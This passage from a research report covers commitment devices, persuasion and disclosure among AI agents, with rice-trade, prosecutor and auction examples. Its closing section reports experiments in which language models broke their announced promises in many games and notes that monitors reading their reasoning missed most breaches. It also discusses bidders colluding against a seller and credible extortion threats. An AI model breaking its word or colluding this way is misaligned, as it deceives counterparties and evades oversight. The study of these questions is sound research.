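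If programs trade only when their text matches, an extra space in one would prevent the trade. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2018) describes a program that doesn't require matching text. It delivers with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs simulate each other through an average of 20 levels until one delivers without running another simulation, and every program above it copies that choice. Against a program that never delivers, this program loses out only 5% of the time.

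Conditional commitments can also fail to determine an outcome. If the seller will deliver only if the buyer does, and the buyer will deliver only if the seller doesn't, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If each will deliver exactly when the other does, the commitments are satisfied whether both deliver or neither does. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) selects the outcome that is better for everyone if there is one, and otherwise gives the players the worst payoff in the game.

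Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet extended the idea from programs to general commitment devices in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). They proved that in a two-player game, such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that players may also decline to commit and instead play the original game.

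Bastianello and Ismail give a short proof for the case without lotteries. Each player promises to take the agreed action if the other does, and otherwise to take whichever action hurts the other most. Breaking the agreement then earns a player no more than it could have guaranteed anyway. In chicken, a driver can guarantee 0 by swerving, so the drivers can agree on 2 each, or on 5 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Conditional commitment lets players cooperate without trusting each other, but it doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

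It is also unclear how well these results apply to language models, whose weights are much harder to understand than a short program. Leskelä adds that an agent might secretly change something in its surroundings before making itself easy to inspect. A more practical approach is to put the condition in a short program that controls the money or the goods. The other side can then check that program without understanding the model.

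### Improving a game without agreeing who wins

Two agents may be unable to agree on an outcome because each expects to win. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that every outcome the agents might reach becomes at least as good for both, and at least one outcome becomes better. They don't have to agree on which outcome they would have reached without the change.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give the example of two countries disputing a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or making an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is always worse than announcing a claim to the disputed part, so neither country claims the whole. This leaves a game of chicken with the same payoffs as the drivers' game. Sending the navy corresponds to going straight.

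If each country expects to win and get 5, they can't agree on a single outcome, because no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. They can still agree to play a token game:

1. Each country privately chooses "navy" or "announcement" and sends a cryptographic commitment to its choice.
2. Both open their commitments.
3. The choices determine a lottery over real actions. The countries draw the result using a joint coin toss that neither can rig, and then carry it out.

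The lotteries include outcomes in which both countries claim the whole seaway but only one sends its navy. That country gets 8 and the other gets −1.

| Token choices | Lottery | Average payoffs | Payoffs in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 20% shared control of the disputed part, 40% the first country wins the whole seaway, 40% the second does | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 2 |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | Two-thirds the first country wins the whole seaway, one-third the second does | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |
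| Both "navy" | 50% shared control of the disputed part, 50% war over it | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last outcome, but its formula gives −4.) This rescaling doesn't change how the choices compare. For example, each country still picks "navy" with probability 3/13 in the equilibrium with random choices.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players ignore actions that are always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the payoffs differ only in scale. Under these assumptions, both countries do at least as well on average as they would have in the original game, no matter who would have won it.

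The second assumption depends on enforcement. If both countries choose "navy", the lottery may require them to fight a war that both would rather call off. If they expect to call it off, choosing "navy" is less dangerous than the table suggests, and they may choose it more often.

An outsider can check afterwards whether the countries acted as the lottery required, so the commitment is ex post verifiable. Some earlier schemes for safe Pareto improvements instead gave delegates altered goals, so others had to verify how the delegates made their decisions. In a token game, others need only observe the token choices, the draw and the players' actions.

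A safe Pareto improvement doesn't always exist. In the rice game from the start of this report, trades at $1.20, $1.50 and $1.80 all split the full $1 of gains, so neither side can get more from any of them unless the other gets less. A change of scale that leaves two of those payoffs unchanged must leave all of them unchanged, including the zero from a failed deal. So no token game can make a failed deal less bad while keeping the rest of the game intact.

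Players can also promise not to use certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. However, a fast method exists for token games that use lotteries.

### What supplies the enforcement

Detecting a broken promise is useful only if breaking it has consequences. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as possible commitment devices for agents. An assurance contract typically binds each person only if enough others join. Agents could use the existing human versions of these devices or new ones designed for them.

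In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract in which the enforcing software holds a family's €300 payment to an agency. The software releases the money once the agency's agent proves that three nights are booked and the visa has been granted, so the family can't refuse to pay. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back. Whether a hotel is good enough is a matter of judgment, so the parties agree at signing on a model and a prompt to rate hotels. The software records each rating, and the agent can't get a better one by asking again about the same evidence.

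The parties have to trust the proof checker, the enforcing software and the tools that report on the outside world, even though they don't have to trust the agent. If the visa tool wrongly reports that the consulate has granted the visa, the software will pay the agency.

A smart contract can hold and release money without a human intermediary, but it can't verify on its own whether a sack of rice has arrived. Courts can consider evidence that no formula covers, but only if there is an identifiable person or firm to sue. Reputation works only if a cheat can't easily return under a new name, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues recommend unique identifiers for agents.

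The rules of an escrow contract can create opportunities for abuse. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse a contract for selling a digital item. The seller first publishes the item's hash, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract hashes what the seller sent. A buyer who falsely disputes the delivery loses its deposit.

Suppose the item is worth $10 to the buyer, the price is $5 and the buyer's deposit is $2. The seller can bind itself to send the real item only if the buyer binds itself to dispute it. A buyer who complies gets the item but loses the deposit, for a gain of $3 instead of $5. A buyer who refuses gets nothing. The seller can do this even though the hash check works perfectly, but it receives the same amount either way, so it has to be at least slightly malicious.

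A second contract in the same study resists this attack. When the parties disagree, both pay a deposit and an arbiter decides who is honest. Because the arbiter sometimes makes mistakes, a seller that provokes a false dispute risks losing money.

### A wrapper checked by computer

In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may defect. In one version, each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. An agent that doubts the other will cooperate may defect, which guarantees it at least 2.

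*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, 2026) presents a software wrapper for such games. Each agent makes a binding attestation to "cooperate" or "defect". One rule that would work is to carry out "cooperate" only if every agent chose it, and otherwise have them all defect. Choosing "defect" then always gives 2, while choosing "cooperate" gives 4 if the other agent does the same and 2 if it doesn't, so an agent never does worse by choosing "cooperate".

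Ondras proved a result of this kind in Lean for all two-player stag hunts and for a class of games with more players. In these games, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for every player. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes automated checks that all 56 components of the work rely only on Lean's standard axioms.

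The main assumption is that the attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. Lean can check what follows from this assumption, but not whether it holds for a real agent. Ondras sketches how attested hardware might supply the attestations, but has only worked out a simple example in Lean. For a language model, whose stated plan may differ from what it does, it would be safer for the wrapper to carry out the action itself. The result also applies only to stag hunts, and the rice exchange is not one, because each side would gain by cheating a partner that delivered.

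### Threats and dictated terms

Commitments can make both promises and threats credible. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player decides whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally, the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would destroy the world over it. But if the second player can irrevocably commit to destroying the world unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over, and the second player never has to carry out the threat.

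A more ordinary case is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hammond and colleagues point out that extortion becomes more effective if the criminal can credibly promise to restore the files. The tools that let an honest seller guarantee delivery would also help the criminal make that promise credible.

An offer of money can work as a threat. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies binding offers in which the target must either pay a fee or receive money whenever it takes a certain action. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken, and Bob is about to swerve. An outsider publicly offers Alice a choice between paying a fee and receiving 3.5 whenever she swerves. If she doesn't pay the fee, swerving becomes her best choice whatever Bob does, so Bob goes straight. Alice then gets 3.5 instead of 5, so she would pay up to 1.5 to avoid the subsidy. The outsider must deposit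 the money to make the offer credible, but gets it back if Alice pays. A smart contract can hold the deposit in place of a notary.

Contracts that depend on other contracts give the first player, or leader, still more power. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that a leader can use them to punish a follower for choosing the wrong contract. In two-player games where both players see every move, the leader can obtain any outcome that the follower prefers to some punishment the leader can impose.

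In the rice negotiation, for example, the seller could commit by contract to refuse any buyer that hasn't bound itself to pay $1.99. The buyer would gain one cent by complying and nothing by refusing. If the buyer moved first, it could use the same tactic to set the price at $1.01. Sun and colleagues report that learning agents have found this tactic in experiments, where one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the gains. The researchers expect agents to compete for the leader's position, perhaps by flooding the network so that other agents' commitments don't arrive.

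### Races to commit

An agent that benefits from committing first has a reason to commit before it knows much about the situation. Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race", in which several parties make commitments that turn out to be incompatible. For example, if two drivers heading toward each other both throw out their steering wheels, neither can swerve to avoid the crash.

A commitment can also provoke what it was meant to prevent. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that an enemy has already ordered its submarines to attack Britain if the prime minister's letter orders retaliation. An order to retaliate would then trigger an attack, while an order not to would leave Britain without a deterrent.

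Automation makes such commitments more credible because it leaves people less time to intervene, but this also makes errors more dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues also describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

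### Binding agreements to collude

Agents can also use commitments against someone outside their agreement. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach show how bidders can use binding contracts to avoid paying a seller.

Suppose a seller has two sacks of rice and three bidders each want one. Everyone knows that a sack is worth $4 to one bidder, $5 to another and $6 to the last. In an ordinary first-price auction, the $5 and $6 bidders each bid $4.01, just enough to outbid the $4 bidder. Now the $6 bidder publishes a contract that commits it to bid two cents if both rivals bind themselves to bid one cent, and $4.01 otherwise.

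| Bidder's value | Gain in the ordinary auction | Average gain if everyone accepts the contract |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0 | About $2.00 |
| $5 | $0.99 | About $2.50 |
| $6 | $1.99 | $5.98 |

The $6 bidder is certain to get a sack, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second one. All three do better than before, so they accept, and the seller's revenue falls from $8.02 to three cents.

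The scheme fails if the lottery isn't attractive enough. If the lowest value were $2 instead of $4, the $5 bidder would gain $2.99 in the ordinary auction and would refuse. In larger auctions, the leader can promise an item to bidders who would otherwise refuse. For values spread evenly over a range, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the scheme works with high probability if there are up to 53% more bidders than items. The scheme also works in second-price auctions. The deposits that stop an auctioneer from inventing bids don't prevent this scheme, because all the bids are real and the bidders open every one.

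### Limiting the power to commit

One remedy is to decide which commitments agents may make. Hammond and colleagues suggest specifying permitted uses and keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions, and mention existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. But a threat may be credible only because nobody can intervene, so an agent's owner may have an incentive to remove the human override. People also don't always use an override when they have one, as the operators in 2003 showed.

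Another suggestion is to let agents renegotiate commitments when circumstances change. This would reduce the damage from mistakes, but it could also weaken useful commitments. If a seller can cancel its forfeit whenever a negotiation stalls, the buyer has a reason to stall. The contract could allow changes only for specified reasons, but someone would have to foresee those reasons and prove that one applied.

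Reputation may favour cooperation over coercion. An agent can build a reputation for keeping promises through profitable trade, but to build one for carrying out threats, it must accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards. Leskelä discusses a central arbitrator that would verify commitments without punishing anyone. It might have to be far more capable than the agents it judged, and could cost more to run than they gained from using it.

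Designers can also look for games in which commitments make no difference. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players bind themselves, in any order, doesn't change the equilibrium payoffs. The escrow contract with an arbiter is resilient in this sense. A game that is resilient when a certain number of players can make commitments is also resilient when fewer can. Checking for resilience is computationally hard in general, but there is an efficient method for two-player games in which both players see every move.

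Greater transparency alone doesn't solve the problem. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), earlier research found that letting agents simulate one another can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. An agent could keep threats from influencing it by refusing to inspect other agents' commitments. But it would also miss the promises that make trade possible, and an opponent that had already bound itself might carry out its threat anyway.

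## Talk, evidence and commitment when one side knows more

An agent that knows more than the other side can commit to a disclosure policy, a rule that fixes in advance what it will reveal in each situation. This commitment can persuade the other side more often than talk alone, and sometimes more often than hard evidence.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case.

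### Three ways to inform a judge

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether each defendant is guilty but can only talk. He would say "guilty" in every case if that led to convictions, so his claims are cheap talk. The judge still thinks guilt is 30% likely and acquits everyone.

Now suppose the prosecutor can prove guilt whenever a defendant is guilty, but he can't fake a proof. He proves guilt in the 30 guilty cases. The judge takes his silence in the other 70 as a sign of innocence, so she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the rest.

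The prosecutor gets more convictions by committing to a disclosure policy. Before he knows the truth, he chooses an investigation. The judge sees his choice, and the law makes him report the result. The best investigation for him gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. That makes 60 "guilty" results, 30 of them wrong. The judge is then exactly 50% sure that each of these defendants is guilty, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows why he chose that investigation. He can't get more than 60 convictions, because she convicts only if at least half the people with that result are guilty, and only 30 defendants are.

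| Out of 100 defendants | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Evidence | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Committed investigation | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge gains nothing from the committed investigation, since she would also be right 70 times if she acquitted everyone without listening. Yet nobody has deceived her in the sense used here, because she correctly believes that each person she convicts is 50% likely to be guilty.

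A rice seller could do the same. Suppose 30% of its sacks are good, and a buyer will take a sack only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller commits to a test that passes every good sack and three in seven bad ones. The buyer then takes the 60% of sacks that pass, and half of those are bad.

The prosecutor must be unable to change the result, because when an investigation clears someone, he would rather report guilt. If he could do so, the judge would treat all his reports as cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that real institutions sometimes provide such commitment. For example, major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender a higher average payoff than full commitment.

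### How commitment can reduce what the other side learns

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) combines talk, evidence and commitment in one model and tests it in a laboratory. The sender announces a disclosure policy. With probability ρ, the message comes from that policy. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and secretly chooses a new message, so a higher ρ means stronger commitment.

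If the prosecutor has no evidence, stronger commitment gives the judge more information. He reports guilt whenever he is free to revise. If ρ is below 4/7, more than 30 innocent people get a "guilty" report even when the announced policy is perfectly honest, so the judge ignores the reports and acquits everyone. If ρ is above 4/7, the prosecutor can choose a policy that produces exactly 30 false reports, and the judge convicts 60 people.

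If the prosecutor has evidence, stronger commitment gives the judge less information. With full commitment, he promises never to prove guilt, and to prove innocence for 40 of the 70 innocent defendants. He stays silent about the other 30 innocent defendants and all 30 guilty ones, and the judge convicts all 60. This plan fails if ρ is below 0.7, because a prosecutor who is free to revise never proves anyone's innocence, and he is then silent about too many innocent people for the judge to convict. He goes back to proving guilt, and the judge learns the truth in every case.

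So proving facts and committing to a policy can have opposite effects. When the informed side could prove facts, the judge went from learning nothing to learning everything. When it could also fully commit to a policy, her decisions were no better than if she had relied on the prior odds alone. Proof that an AI agent follows a fixed disclosure policy should not by itself reassure a buyer, who also needs to know what the policy leaves out.

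### Why silence can reveal everything

The judge learned the truth from evidence partly by drawing a conclusion from silence. The same reasoning works with many grades of quality, where economists call it unraveling. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

Suppose a kilogram of rice is worth $1.00, $1.25, $1.50, $1.75 or $2.00, with equal probability. Only the seller knows which, but it can prove the value at no cost with a laboratory certificate. Buyers pay what they expect the rice to be worth.

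1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $1.50. Sellers of $1.75 and $2.00 rice would do better by showing their certificates.
2. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have one of the three lower grades, which average $1.25. The seller of $1.50 rice would therefore show its certificate too.
3. That leaves two grades, with an average of about $1.13, so the seller of $1.25 rice shows its certificate.
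4. Only the seller of $1.00 rice has no reason to show a certificate, and its silence reveals the grade.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't protect a seller from this reasoning. A range proof that the rice is worth at least $1.25 reveals nothing else by itself. But a buyer who knows that the seller could have proved any higher minimum that was true will assume that the rice is worth exactly $1.25.

### When unraveling fails

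Buyers may not know whether a seller has any evidence. Suppose only half the sellers of each grade of rice have a certificate. Sellers of the two lowest grades can then hide their certificates and look like sellers that never had one. They gain by doing this because buyers pay about $1.39 for rice sold without a certificate, more than either grade is worth. An AI agent today can similarly claim that it lacks a signed record or the software to produce a proof. That claim will become less believable as signed records and proof software become more common.

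Proofs can also cost too much. If a certificate costs 30 cents, the seller of $1.25 rice will never buy one, because it would keep only 95 cents and could get at least $1.00 by staying silent. Some buyers may not see what a seller's silence implies.

Unraveling also depends on buyers paying more for every small improvement. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies buyers who choose among only a few options. If a buyer can only take or leave a sack of rice at a fixed price, a seller of excellent rice gains nothing by distinguishing itself from a seller whose rice is just good enough. Both can make the same vague but true statement, and so can some sellers whose rice is slightly worse.

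Finally, some agents don't want the other side to know their type, however favourable it is. If a rice buyer proves exactly what the rice is worth to it, the seller will charge that amount, but the buyer may gain from a partial proof. In the earlier example, a seller with a cost of $1.00 charges $1.50 because it thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $2. If a buyer proves that its value is at most $1.50, perhaps with a signed quote from another shop, the seller's best price for that buyer falls to $1.25. Buyers with values between $1.25 and $1.50 can now trade, and the seller's average profit rises by 25%.

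Ali and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where one agent knows more, evidence without commitment can support almost every pair of average payoffs that the informed agent could produce by committing to a disclosure policy. The informed agent therefore gains almost nothing from commitment, provided the players settle on the equilibrium it prefers.

### When a sender with evidence gains from commitment

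The prosecutor gets 60 convictions with commitment and 30 with evidence alone. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) explains that he needs commitment because his best investigation clears some innocent defendants but not others who are identical. Without commitment, he would send the message that leads to conviction in every innocent case, and the judge would stop believing it.

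The prosecutor can avoid this problem if the cases differ in some detail that he can make true statements about. Suppose each of 100 defendants has a secret file number, from 1 to 30 for the guilty and from 31 to 100 for the innocent. When a defendant's number is 60 or lower, the prosecutor proves only that. He can't prove it if the number is, say, 75. Half the people numbered 1 to 60 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The judge again convicts 60 people, although the prosecutor has committed to nothing and every proof is true.

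This proof is an ordinary range proof with a limit that suits the prover. The judge could insist on proof that the number is at most 30, and would then learn the truth in every case. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a receiver who can set the standard of proof should do so before the sender offers a proof.

Titova and Zhang find that evidence can replace commitment if one of the sender's best policies leads to exactly one action in each situation and never leaves the sender worse off than telling the whole truth. When the receiver has only two options and there are many possible situations, each unlikely, commitment gives the sender almost no extra benefit.

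A third option can make commitment valuable again, though perhaps not by much. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer who expects at least 0.75 takes the product with an add-on, and one who expects from 0.5 up to 0.75 takes the product alone. The seller earns $1 from the bundle. If it earns $0.50 from the product alone, it can do as well with evidence as with commitment, making about $0.56 on average, compared with $0.38 under full disclosure.

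If the product alone earns $0.60, the best policy has sellers with quality as high as 0.83 offer it without the add-on. But any seller with quality above 0.75 would rather prove its quality and sell the bundle, so the policy requires commitment. The average rises only slightly, from about $0.609 to $0.613.

### Secret tests and refunds

A sender may be able to commit to running one test but not to avoiding others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that runs a public test and can then secretly run more, showing only the results it likes. The paper cites figures showing that sponsors met the one-year deadline for only 40.9% of the 4,209 clinical trials whose results they had to report in 2018 and 2019.

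In one example, a receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender wants the highest number possible. The receiver chooses 3 if a good state is at least two-thirds likely, 2 if it is less likely than that but at least one-third likely, and 0 otherwise. If the public test leaves the probability at one-half, the sender could secretly run a decisive second test and show the result only if it is good. A receiver who suspects this will treat a missing second result as bad news, even if the sender never ran a second test.

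If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender can show that it is hiding no results by running that many uninformative tests and disclosing every result. If the receiver is unsure of the maximum, the sender may be unable to get the full benefit of commitment. AI agents are likely to have this problem, because software can often repeat a test easily and outsiders cannot count the runs. The prosecutor does not have this problem. His investigation leaves the judge either certain of innocence or already willing to convict, so he has nothing to gain from a further test.

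*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, the sender chooses all its tests in private and then decides what to show. The sender can still match the payoff from full commitment if the game meets a "punishing-action condition", which, as the name suggests, concerns the receiver's means of punishing the sender.

A promise to pay can also replace commitment to a policy. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, considers payments that depend on facts both sides can verify after the decision. A shopkeeper who promises a refund for defective goods has less reason to recommend them, so the customer can believe the recommendation without seeing evidence. A prosecutor who had to pay a large enough penalty for every wrongful conviction would recommend conviction only for the guilty.

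Geffner proves that a sender can reach the full persuasion payoff by committing to a lottery over penalties. In the prosecutor's case, the lottery works like this:

1. The prosecutor publicly commits to a draw between two contracts. With probability 4/7, he gets one with a heavy penalty for wrongful convictions. With probability 3/7, he gets one with no penalty.
2. Only he sees which contract he has drawn.
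3. With the penalty, he recommends conviction only for the guilty. Without it, he recommends conviction for everyone.
4. The judge hears "convict" for all 30 guilty defendants and, on average, 30 innocent ones, so she follows the advice.

He never has to pay the penalty, and the judge is no better off than with the committed investigation. A refund promise therefore protects a buyer only if the buyer knows it applies to this sale.

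Payments from both sides can also do harm. Geffner shows that if sender and receiver commit to payments at the same time, their total gains can be lower than in any equilibrium without payments. If the receiver commits first, an equilibrium with the largest possible total gains always exists, but bad equilibria may exist too.

### Revealing a secret on agreed conditions

An agent may withhold good evidence because showing it would also expose other information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes that agents commit to reveal their secrets only to others that have made suitable commitments themselves.

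In the main example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if Country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

This example uses the formulas in the 2022 version of the paper. The territory is worth 1, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong Country 2 wins 60% of the time and a weak one 30%, and Country 1 thinks Country 2 is 55% likely to be strong. Attacking the weak point raises Country 1's payoff by 0.05 and lowers Country 2's by 0.15. Attacking the wrong place lowers Country 1's payoff by 0.10, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. Each cell gives Country 1's payoff and then Country 2's.

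| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.50 (war) |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.85, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.35 |
| Inspection on agreed conditions | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |

Without an inspection, Country 1 offers 0.20, which only a weak Country 2 accepts. A strong Country 2 prefers war to an unconditional inspection, because it gets 0.50 from fighting but would be left with 0.35 after Country 1 attacked its weak point. Under the agreed conditions, Country 1 commits to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. Both types of Country 2 do better than without an inspection, and Country 1's average payoff rises from 0.525 to 0.535.

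A weak Country 2 would like to pass for a strong one and collect 0.60. It can't, because the disclosure is verifiable.

### The device and the theorem

Each player submits a commitment device with two parts. One part determines who is told the player's secret, and the other determines how the player acts. Both depend on the devices the other players have submitted.

1. The players settle on a target outcome and a device for each player.
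2. A device reveals its owner's secret to every player that submitted the agreed device.
3. If all the devices are as agreed, the players carry out the target outcome, using the secrets they have shared.
4. If one player submits a different device, the others share their secrets among themselves but not with that player, and choose the actions that hurt it most.

Like Tennenholtz's programs, the devices only check for an exact match. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach a feasible outcome in equilibrium if and only if it gives each player, whatever that player's secret, at least as much as the player could expect under that punishment.

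An earlier theorem by Forges covered commitment devices without verifiable disclosure. In that setting, the outcome also had to leave nobody with a reason to lie about their secret, which can rule out efficient bargaining. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value may miss some worthwhile trades. If the rice agents could verify each other's reservation prices, and reveal them only after both had committed to split the gain evenly, they would never miss a worthwhile deal.

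Conditional disclosure is unnecessary if a player can reveal just the useful part of its secret. If Country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, a strong Country 2 would do so, and unraveling would then reveal the weaker ones. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove one fact without revealing others, so they should reduce the need for conditional devices.

They don't remove it entirely. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, two firms bid for a prize, and even the loser pays its bid. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without disclosure, a firm with value 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects to gain 0.32. With conditional devices, the firms can compare their values and agree that the higher-value firm bids a token amount, say 0.01, and the other bids nothing. The same firm then expects to gain about 0.63. Anyone collecting the bids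 would lose almost all of that income, so this is also a way to collude.

### What this asks of real agents

DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's program, which simulates the other side instead of requiring an exact match. With a small probability ε, their version reveals its secret and cooperates without checking, so a cheat can gain at most u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. That is about 11% of u if ε is 5%, and about 2% if ε is 1%.

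Real agents would have to show that the program they share is the one that controls them, and to share it without exposing the private information it contains. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an agent can reveal only its strategy. Separating them is difficult for a neural network, whose commitments may be implicit in its weights.

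Another suggestion is to put copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act outside it. The copies report only the actions and secrets that the devices allow, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything else. Developers would still have to make their devices compatible, and the agents would have to agree on a target outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton say no current AI system or human institution has the transparency this requires, and present the theory as an ideal to work towards.

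### Tools for each arrangement

The cryptographic tools described earlier fit these arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | What the receiver has to check | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|
| Free talk | Nothing | None; a hash or signature fixes the claim but doesn't make it true |
| Evidence | The claim matches the real record | A record signed by an outsider, with a zero-knowledge proof if part of it must stay secret |
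| Commitment to a disclosure policy | The policy, and that every message follows it | A public policy that attested hardware runs, or a proof that the policy produced each message |
| Refund or penalty | The facts, after the decision | Escrow or a smart contract that holds a deposit, with a trusted report of the facts |
| Conditional disclosure | The other side's device, before any secret leaves | An enclave, or secure multi-party computation, which lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs |

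The buyer has to know before the sale that the seller's test passes three in seven bad sacks, so a hash of the disclosure policy is not enough. The seller also must not be able to choose the random numbers that decide which bad sacks pass, just as a model's owner must not choose its random seed. A joint coin toss would prevent the seller from choosing them.

Secret extra tests are harder to prevent. A public log can show which tests the seller registered, but not that the seller ran no others. Attested hardware can't rule out extra tests either if the seller can examine the rice itself. The buyer would need an independent laboratory to hold the sample, or a reason to believe that further tests would cost the seller more than the seller could earn from them.

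## Experiments with promises and binding agreements

The theory above assumes that agents work out which action benefits them most and expect others to do the same. Researchers have tested how language models and people behave when their promises are binding and when they are not.

Lying differs from failing to cooperate, and most of these experiments measure only one of the two. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), each agent had 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group. Grok cooperated only 16% of the time without communication, yet its deception rate was 0.9%. Qwen contributed nothing in that setting, and it broke 13.3% of the 143 explicit promises it made elsewhere in the study.

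### Promises written by the experimenters

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each prompt gave a model the rules and every player's public announcement, including its own, and asked for its real action, which the others would not see. Models were instructed to maximise their own payout, and nothing enforced the announcements. The models deviated from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios.

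The harm from such a breach depends on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets nothing. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does, but everyone loses $5 if nobody does. If two of three players have announced that they will volunteer and one backs out, that player gains $1 and the others lose nothing. If only one player has announced this and then backs out, all three lose $5.

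Shi and colleagues sorted breaches by their effects, assuming that the other players kept their word. Models made a breach 72.9% of the time when it could help the agent without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could help the agent at the group's expense. Some breaches were generous, as in a fishing game where agents often caught fewer fish than they had announced, which stopped the shared lake from collapsing.

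The 56.6% figure is weak evidence about lying, because the models did not make the promises themselves. The experimenters assigned every possible combination of promises so that all nine models faced the same choices. The other players also existed only in the prompt, so breaking a promise misled nobody.

If every announcement came up equally often, a model that ignored its own announcement would depart from it in half of the scenarios in the three two-action games and five-sixths of those in the three six-action games, for an average of 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7% at every group size. The nine-model average is not far below that, so the announcement seems to have had little effect on most models' actions. Qwen3-30B, at 29.4%, was the clear exception.

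A separate model, GPT-5.1, read the agents' written reasoning in 20,428 cases where they broke their word, and scored how far they recognised that they were doing so. For most models, the reasoning showed little or no recognition in the majority of cases. The agents may have noticed without writing it down, but a monitor that searches their reasoning for talk of lying would miss most of these cases.

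### Promises that agents make themselves

Shi and colleagues argue that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this with three models: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round:

1. Each agent wrote a private plan, stating what it intended to do and what it would announce.
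2. The agents made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones.
3. Each agent chose its real action.
4. Everyone saw all the announcements, actions and payoffs, and scored how far they trusted each of the others.

Nothing enforced the announcements, although an agent that broke one could lose the others' trust. When every agent in a group ran on the same model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude in one game to 98.6% for Llama in another. Each model's rate also varied widely between games. GPT-5.2, for example, broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma and 15.3% in the weakest-link game.

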